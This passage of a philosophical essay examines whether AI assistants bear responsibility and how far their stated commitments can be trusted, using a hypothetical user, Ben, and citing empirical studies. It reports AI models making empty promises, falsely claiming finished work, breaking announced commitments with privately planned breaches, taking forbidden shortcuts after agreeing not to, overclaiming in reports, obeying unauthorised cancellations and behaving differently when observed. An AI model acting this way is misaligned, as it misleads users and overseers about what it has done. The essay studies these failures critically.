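To have a duty, an agent presumably has to understand something of why it should act. When we say a ladder ought to hold a heavy man, we use "ought" only in Pereboom's evaluative sense, and any duty belongs to the ladder's maker. The assistant is less like a ladder because Ben can direct it by giving it an instruction, but that isn't enough to give it a duty, since he can also direct a thermostat by turning a dial.

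One sign of this would be the assistant following the purpose of Ben's instruction in cases he had not foreseen. For example, if his brother asked only for the nearest bus stop, an assistant that grasped the purpose would withhold that too. If it did this reliably, one could fairly argue that it had a duty to protect Ben, at least in a thin sense, although someone who agrees with Keshet would call its behavior a good imitation.

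Determinism gives no special reason to deny the assistant this duty. If Haji is right that determined agents have no duties, then in a deterministic world Ada would have none either. If the weak "can" is enough for her, it should also be enough for the assistant, which might have withheld the address if the message had looked more suspicious.

A more practical problem is that breaking a duty usually creates new ones. If Ada had given away the address, she would owe Ben a warning, an apology and perhaps help finding somewhere else to live. The assistant could send a warning, but it has no money for a new flat, and its apology would mean little to Ben if he thought it regretted nothing. Even if the assistant had a duty to protect him, he would still need a person or company to have one too.

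### Training as manipulation

Developers shape a model's dispositions before anyone uses it, much as neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life in one of Pereboom's four cases. A developer that trains a model to please users because pleased users pay has even shaped it for the developer's own benefit. Someone who excuses Plum might excuse the model for the same reason.

But if the assistant lacks the capacities that Pereboom gives Plum, it is not responsible, however it was trained. Developers also have less control than Pereboom's neuroscientists. They choose the data and decide which answers to reinforce, but Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the programmer of a system that learns does not really know which patterns the system has used. Probably nobody at the company wanted the assistant to trust couriers, so that disposition is more like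 an accident of Plum's ordinary upbringing.

The comparison does not excuse the developer, whatever it implies for the assistant. Most readers who excuse Plum would blame the neuroscientists. Even someone who does not excuse Plum can blame them fully, as Frankfurt did with Smith and Jones, because one party's responsibility does not reduce another's.

This helps address the worry in the Sharif University paper that developers will escape blame by claiming "the system decided, not us". The excuse would fail even if the system did decide. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, an article about Martela's study, suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the agent. But in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela compares the developer to the owner of a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner still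 has to keep it under control. He thinks the developer likewise keeps the main responsibility.

### Protesting to a machine

Pereboom and Caruso's forward-looking blame may seem well suited to machines, since it can serve a purpose even if nobody deserves to suffer. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), an experimental study of how people blame artificial agents, predicts that blame will be an important source of feedback for such agents.

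While Ben's complaint remains in the text that the model is continuing, it affects the probabilities of everything that follows, and the assistant may well stop answering couriers. The complaint changes the model's weights only if the developer uses it in later training. Otherwise, the assistant will be as trusting as before in a new conversation, unless its program has stored the complaint.

Ben could also get the same result by adding "this includes couriers" to his instructions, which would not imply that the assistant had done anything wrong. Unlike an instruction, a protest tells someone that she has wronged another person and asks her to recognize it. If the assistant cannot recognize such a thing, an angry message is only a roundabout way of adjusting a machine. That might have satisfied d'Holbach, but Ben wants someone to understand what happened to him, so he has more reason to protest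 to the company.

### The responsibility gap

The company may answer that it could not have known what the assistant would do. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would leave a "responsibility gap". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that with ordinary machines we typically hold the operator responsible, or sometimes the manufacturer if the machine does not behave as specified. Matthias thought this practice would break down with learning machines.

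1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can always do so.
3. So there will be harms for which neither is responsible.
4. The machine is not responsible for them either.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. In his example, a weapon deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, the commander did not choose this one, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

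*The Start Button Problem* (2025) illustrates the gap with a factory. If a person presses the start button and the machines do what they always do, she is responsible for the product. If the robots adapt in a way she could neither foresee nor control, and the result harms someone, it may be too much to hold her wholly responsible.

Matthias's argument is weakest where it infers that people are not responsible for acts they could not predict. An owner who can know that her dog bites is answerable for letting it off the lead, even if she cannot know which child it will bite. Suppose tests show that an assistant gives away a private address in one of every 2,000 attempts to get one. A company that expects 10 million attempts a year should expect about 5,000 disclosures. Nobody at the company can predict whose addresses will be disclosed, but they know roughly how many will be when they decide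 to release the assistant.

This reply does not cover kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. But people can owe repair without being to blame, as Ada did when the wind broke her friend's vase. A law could similarly require companies to pay for harm done by their agents, however careful the companies had been. Such a law would not depend on any claim about what anyone deserves, so a hard determinist could support it.

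Ben may still not know which company to approach, because one firm may have built his assistant on another firm's language model and connected it to tools from several more. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the agent, the program that coordinates the model and the tools, as the focal point of responsibility for the service. In the paper's account, the agent represents the intentions of its author or designer and must reject false results from its tools. On this approach, Ben could complain to the firm that built the assistant and leave that firm to resolve the matter with its suppliers.

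Keshet divides responsibility more widely, among designers, deployers, users and institutions. This may describe the causes better, since several of these parties could have prevented the disclosure. But *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which applies Matthias's idea to language models that give advice, warns that each party can cite the system's complexity to reduce its own share of responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also warns that responsibility could become too diffuse to have any effect. Naming one firm that must answer first would help Ben more than a complete list of everyone involved.

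Even if that firm explains what happened, pays for Ben's move and corrects the assistant, perhaps nobody deserves to suffer for the disclosure. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016, and worried that people who wanted someone to punish would look for scapegoats. Ada would say that machines did not create this gap, because she thinks nobody deserves to suffer for what humans do either.

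## What an artificial agent's stated commitments are worth

Ben keeps using the assistant that gave away his old address. He tells it to keep his new address private, as he did with the old one, and it replies, "I will not share your address with anyone." He can ask how likely this is to be true without deciding whether the assistant has duties or meets List's conditions for free will. Ada's promise raised his credence because people who mean to keep quiet are more willing to promise, and because promising might give her a motive. An assistant's promise could also be a sign or a cause of what it does later, but only under conditions that we can normally assume people meet.

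1. The assistant has the means to do what it says it will do.
2. When the time comes, it still has a record of what it said.
3. The model's weights and its instructions are still the same, or close enough.
4. What it says varies with what it is disposed to do. If it would say "I will" in any case, Ben learns nothing from hearing it.

When Ada says she will ring tomorrow, Ben takes it for granted that she will remember the conversation and still be the same person. It is reasonable to ask whether an AI assistant that makes a similar promise will remember the conversation, and whether someone will have replaced its underlying model by then.

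### Promises without the means

Suppose Ben asks a chatbot to remind him tomorrow morning to pay his rent, and it answers, "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am." A simple chatbot runs only when someone writes to it, so it won't send the reminder. Ben would have been better off with a refusal, because he would then have set an alarm.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if it concerns something after the current reply and the agent has no way to carry it out. For example, the agent may promise an email it has no tool to send, promise to act at a time when it won't be running, or promise that a colleague will call back when it has no way to ask one. Emptiness depends only on what the agent can do, so an engineer can usually detect it as soon as the agent makes the promise. This differs from van Inwagen's test for defective promises, which depends on what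 the promiser believes about her abilities.

The researchers put 293 requests to four fairly small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each request was for a reminder, news of some event, a call from a staff member, a later delivery, or for the model to remember something for next time. A reply failed if it made an empty promise, falsely claimed that the job was already done, or promised something without using a tool that could have arranged it. The table gives the results for a general-purpose assistant that had no information about when it would run again.

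| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
| --- | --- |
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to staff | 23.7% |

Agents with no tools made an empty promise in 37.2 percent of replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in another 8.7 percent. Agents with a memory tool could make a new error, and in 10.4 percent of replies they claimed to have saved a preference without saving anything.

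GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed in only 4.4 percent of its replies without tools. The rate was low mostly because the model openly declined requests. That figure needs some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. Human annotators also found that it sometimes counted a polite refusal or a question as an empty promise. Even if every such disagreement were resolved in the models' favour, the small models' failure rate without tools would be at least 31.5 percent. The researchers wrote more than half of the requests from templates, and these produced more failures than the rest. Requests from collections of voice commands led to failures about 26 percent of the time.

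The simplest remedy was a short paragraph telling the model, among other things, that it runs only when the user writes. When the agent had no tools, this cut failures from 45.9 to 25.0 percent. It made no difference when the agent had a scheduler, because telling a model when it runs does not make it use the scheduler. A stricter instruction, to use the right tool or refuse, removed most of the failures when the agent had no tools, but it also made models with a scheduler more likely to refuse reminders they could have set. Ben can more simply look for the reminder in his calendar, and if it is there, he doesn't need to rely on the promise.

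### Keeping track of a promise

An agent that can keep a promise may still lose track of it, or drop it because the wrong person told it to. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, using scripted conversations at an imaginary company. An employee asks her team's shared assistant to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final. The assistant agrees in a reply the researchers wrote. Other messages follow, and in most of the conversations someone tries to cancel the request before the assistant is due to act.

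Philosophers of promising generally hold that the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it. Wei and colleagues give this power to the employee who made the request, anyone she names, and anyone the company's policy authorises. Her manager doesn't have it automatically. If a colleague says she no longer needs the room, the assistant should ask her. If he says the room is closed on Friday, the assistant should check, since anyone may supply a fact.

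The table shows how often six models went wrong when their instructions did not mention who could cancel the promise. In the last column, the message came from a colleague or an automated program with no authority to cancel it.

| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody cancelled | Carried it out after the requester directly cancelled | Dropped it without asking her after someone else's message |
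| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when an unauthorised message arrived, so it seems to have been forgetting them rather than obeying anyone. Some of the figures in the first column have a more innocent explanation. One type of request asked for an announcement to be posted but left out the text, and several models asked for the text instead of posting.

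Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged a cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few messages later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never carried out a promise that the requester had directly cancelled, but it wrongly dropped 89 percent of promises when a colleague told it to. gpt-6.1-sol dropped 83 percent in the same situation, though when the colleague only hinted, it usually asked the requester.

Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep a ledger of what they had promised, to whom, and whether they still owed it. Qwen3.5-9B had carried out 67 percent of the promises that the requester or her delegate had cancelled, but only 6 percent once it had a ledger. Without a rule about who may cancel a promise, however, the models recorded many unauthorised cancellations as valid and acted on them. gpt-6-luna handled 83 percent of cases correctly with both a ledger and a rule, and 49 percent with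 the rule alone.

Nietzsche thought that people had to acquire a "memory of the will" before they could promise. For an assistant, this memory can be a written record, but the record has to be correct. Ben's brother might falsely write, "Ben says it's fine to give out his address now." The experiments involved colleagues, not hostile strangers, so they don't show how often such a message would work. But when someone reported that the requester had cancelled, and the instructions did not mention who could cancel, four of the six models checked with the requester at most 10 percent of the time. Under the same instructions, gpt-6.1-sol checked 89 percent of the time when the report came from a colleague, but never when it came from the requester's manager.

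### Promises that cost something to keep

An agent may also remember a promise and break it because it gains by doing so. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games where players announce a move and then privately choose one. In one game, five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap dish gives a diner $5 of enjoyment and costs $2, and an expensive one gives $10 and costs $8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains another $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, a fifth of the extra $6. But if everyone switches, each diner comes out only $2 ahead.

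Across all the games, the models departed from the move they had announced in 56.6 percent of scenarios. They were more likely to do so when it would benefit them without harming the group than when it would benefit them at the group's expense. Most models' written reasoning showed little or no sign that they were breaking their word.

These figures are weaker evidence about promises than they seem. The researchers chose the announcements and told each model what it had announced. They argue that a model willing to depart from an assigned commitment would probably depart from its own, but a person could reasonably feel less bound by a promise that someone else had made in her name. The researchers also instructed the models to maximise their payout, so a model that departed from its commitment, like someone who bluffs at poker, has not shown that it would break a promise in other settings.

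A follow-up removed the first of these problems. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let three models plan privately, write their own announcements and then act, over ten rounds of each game. When all the players used the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9 percent in another. GPT-5.2 ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the games with the highest rates, the models had privately planned more than 90 percent of these breaches in advance.

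Even a very high rate of broken announcements can be harmless. In the restaurant game, Llama players broke 98.4 percent of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, so they all did better than if they had kept their word. Anyone who knew their record could have predicted their orders while ignoring their announcements, which were useless as a guide. The researchers warn against treating any of their rates as estimates for systems in ordinary use.

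Models have kept their promises much more often in other games. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where agents decide how many tokens to contribute to a group, the worst model broke 13.3 percent of its 143 explicit promises, and the others broke a far smaller share. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes one exchange in which Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round and did, and another in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected against a partner who had cooperated.

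### When the answer is always yes

An AI assistant may agree to almost anything a user asks. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked models to open a set of files one at a time without using shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed all ten times and took a shortcut each time. If an assistant agrees whether or not it will comply, its agreement should not change Ben's credence, just as a promise should not when breakers promise as often as keepers. Shin tested models that are now old, so newer ones may behave better. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from zero to about 75 percent, which suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on the model's word.

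Ben might ask a more general question, such as whether the assistant values privacy. The evidence that answers to such questions predict conduct is weak. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' stated values with the values shown by their choices in 3,000 realistic dilemmas, and found only limited agreement. The models made almost identical choices, so any differences in their stated values would have been a poor guide to differences in their conduct. People in the study showed a similar gap between their stated values and their choices.

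*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models often depart from their stated values even when they reason about them before acting. The study used 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values, reasoned, and wrote dialogue. Correcting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

Some of this gap may come from how the questions are asked. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), earlier researchers found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on the way they are elicited. "I value privacy" is also vague, and two people who both say it may disagree about whether a courier should be given someone's address. A specific commitment such as "I will not share your address with anyone" is much easier to test.

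### Twenty commitments kept

Ben can test it by having friends write to the assistant with various excuses for needing his address. Suppose that in each of 20 trials, the assistant commits to withholding the address and does so. How confident should he be about the next trial?

Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that could predict everything, also gave a rule for questions like this. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). For Ben, this is 21 ÷ 22, or about 0.95.

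1. Let *p* be the assistant's chance of keeping any one commitment. Before the trials, Ben treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. For a given *p*, the chance of keeping 20 out of 20 is *p*²⁰. So, by Bayes' rule, he now gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*²⁰.
3. His credence that the assistant will keep the next commitment is the average of *p* under these weights. This is the area under the curve *p*²¹ divided by the area under *p*²⁰, or (1 ÷ 22) ÷ (1 ÷ 21), which is 21 ÷ 22.

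The rule's starting assumption is questionable. If Ben already knew that similar assistants almost never disclose addresses, he should begin with more confidence than the rule allows. But the rule is still useful because it keeps him from treating 20 successes as proof that the assistant never fails.

It also shows that 20 trials establish little. Ben's credence that the assistant will keep *all* of the next 20 commitments is 21 ÷ 41, or about 0.51. An assistant that gives away an address once in every 2,000 attempts would pass a test of 20 about 99 percent of the time. Under Laplace's rule, Ben would need to see 998 successes without a failure to have a credence of 0.999 that the assistant will keep its next commitment.

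### Reports and logs

Ben also has to count correctly how often the assistant has kept its word. He can't rely on the assistant's own count, because agents' accounts of their own work are often unreliable.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, then compared their final reports with records of which files they had opened. The standard was lenient, since one distinctive line was enough to count a file as opened. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of these runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

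Suppose Ben's assistant had failed in 5 of the 20 trials and admitted only one failure, roughly the rate of admission in that study. Going by its reports, Ben would count 19 successes, and Laplace's rule would give him 20 ÷ 22, or 0.91. If he checked the messages it had actually sent, he would count 15 successes and get 16 ÷ 22, or 0.73.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of ordinary use, suggests how such mistakes might escape notice. It analysed 5,851 sessions in which programmers used coding agents, comparing what the agents planned, what an automatic log showed they did, and what they reported afterwards. In sessions where plans and actions could be compared, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of their planned steps. This is not the same as breaking a promise, because someone who finds a better way to fix a program should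 change her plan. Sessions where agents departed further from their plans were no more likely to need human correction.

The agents mentioned only about one action in eleven in their reports, which is unsurprising, since a typical session had 59 actions and readers don't want a full list. It is more worrying that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. The researchers can't explain this, but it makes a report a particularly poor guide to whether an agent did what it said it would.

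### Running the same case again

If Ben can see the log, he has a fairly ordinary kind of evidence, much like Ada's record with her friends' secrets. The developer can get a better kind, because engineers can use saved files to restore the model to an earlier state and run it from there as many times as they like, much as God rewound the universe to replay Alice's choice.

Nobody can test Ada repeatedly from the same starting state. If Ben tested her with 20 invented secrets, she would remember the earlier ones, and would probably guess what he was doing and be offended. She might keep the twentieth because she had kept the first nineteen. An assistant restored to the same state before each trial has no memory of the previous trials, so they can't influence the next one.

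The trials have to differ in some way, because if the engineers restore the seed along with everything else, they get 20 identical runs, which count as only one trial. Changing the seed shows how often the assistant keeps its word in that one situation. Changing the message shows whether it still does so when the supposed courier is more polite or gives a better excuse.

Reruns can also show whether a promise causes later conduct or is merely a sign of it. Vanberg had to compare different groups of students because he could not put the same student in the same position with and without a promise. Engineers can delete "I will not share your address with anyone" from the text and rerun the model with nothing else changed. Suppose the model withholds the address in 960 of 1,000 runs with the sentence and in 900 of 1,000 without it. The promise then seems to have raised the rate by about 6 percentage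 points. If the two rates were the same, Ben could ignore the promise and look only at the record.

The developer can learn all this even if a promise to the developer would be void, as Pruss's argument about people who determine their promisers might suggest. But if a restored assistant searches the web or exchanges messages with people, its second run may go differently for reasons outside the model. Engineers can use recorded pages and scripted replies instead, though scripted replies are less inventive than those of real people.

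### When the next case is different

Laplace's rule assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the trials. To allow for doubt about this, Ben can let *q* be his credence that the next case resembles the trials in the ways that matter. Suppose that if it doesn't, he has no better estimate than 0.5. His credence that the assistant will keep its word is then *q* × 0.95 + (1 − *q*) × 0.5, which is 0.86 if *q* is 0.8 and about 0.73 if *q* is 0.5.

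A new prompt is one reason to lower *q*. The developer may add a paragraph to the assistant's instructions to make it friendlier to delivery companies, without considering Ben. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, one paragraph about who may cancel a promise raised the share of cases that gpt-6.1-sol handled correctly from 50 to 81 percent. The same paragraph made gpt-6-luna more than twice as likely to carry out promises that the requester or her delegate had cancelled. It is hard to predict whether a new prompt will make an assistant more or less reliable, so the trials need repeating after each change.

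A model update can do more, because it may replace all the weights. The assistant's name and friendly manner might stay the same while the underlying model changes from, say, Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.8-27B. A user who had learned to worry that the assistant would ignore her cancellations would now need to worry that it would obey cancellations from anyone else. Those two models differ in size as well as version, so not every update will have such a large effect. The new model may also find the old promise in a stored record and keep it. But the old model's 20 successes are then mainly evidence about the record and the instructions, and much weaker evidence about the new model.

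Higher stakes weaken the inference in people too. If Ada has kept 20 secrets about things like surprise parties, Ben should be less sure that she would keep one that a newspaper wanted to buy. An assistant may be pursuing a goal that the promise obstructs, such as finishing a task or satisfying an insistent customer. The games that Shi and colleagues used did not directly test larger and smaller stakes, but they show that the same model can keep every announcement under one set of payoffs and break most of them under another. A record from cases where keeping its word didn't conflict with the assistant's goals is therefore little help in predicting what it will do when there is a conflict. A model can also behave differently when it judges that it is being observed, in which case a good record in tests would overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

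Laplace's rule therefore doesn't apply well to the brother. Ben's friends sent 20 fairly simple messages, while his brother knows a great deal about him and may try for weeks. Ben could make the trials more like the case he fears by asking his friends to be more devious. Or he could keep his new address out of every file and message the assistant can read, so that it could not break its promise.
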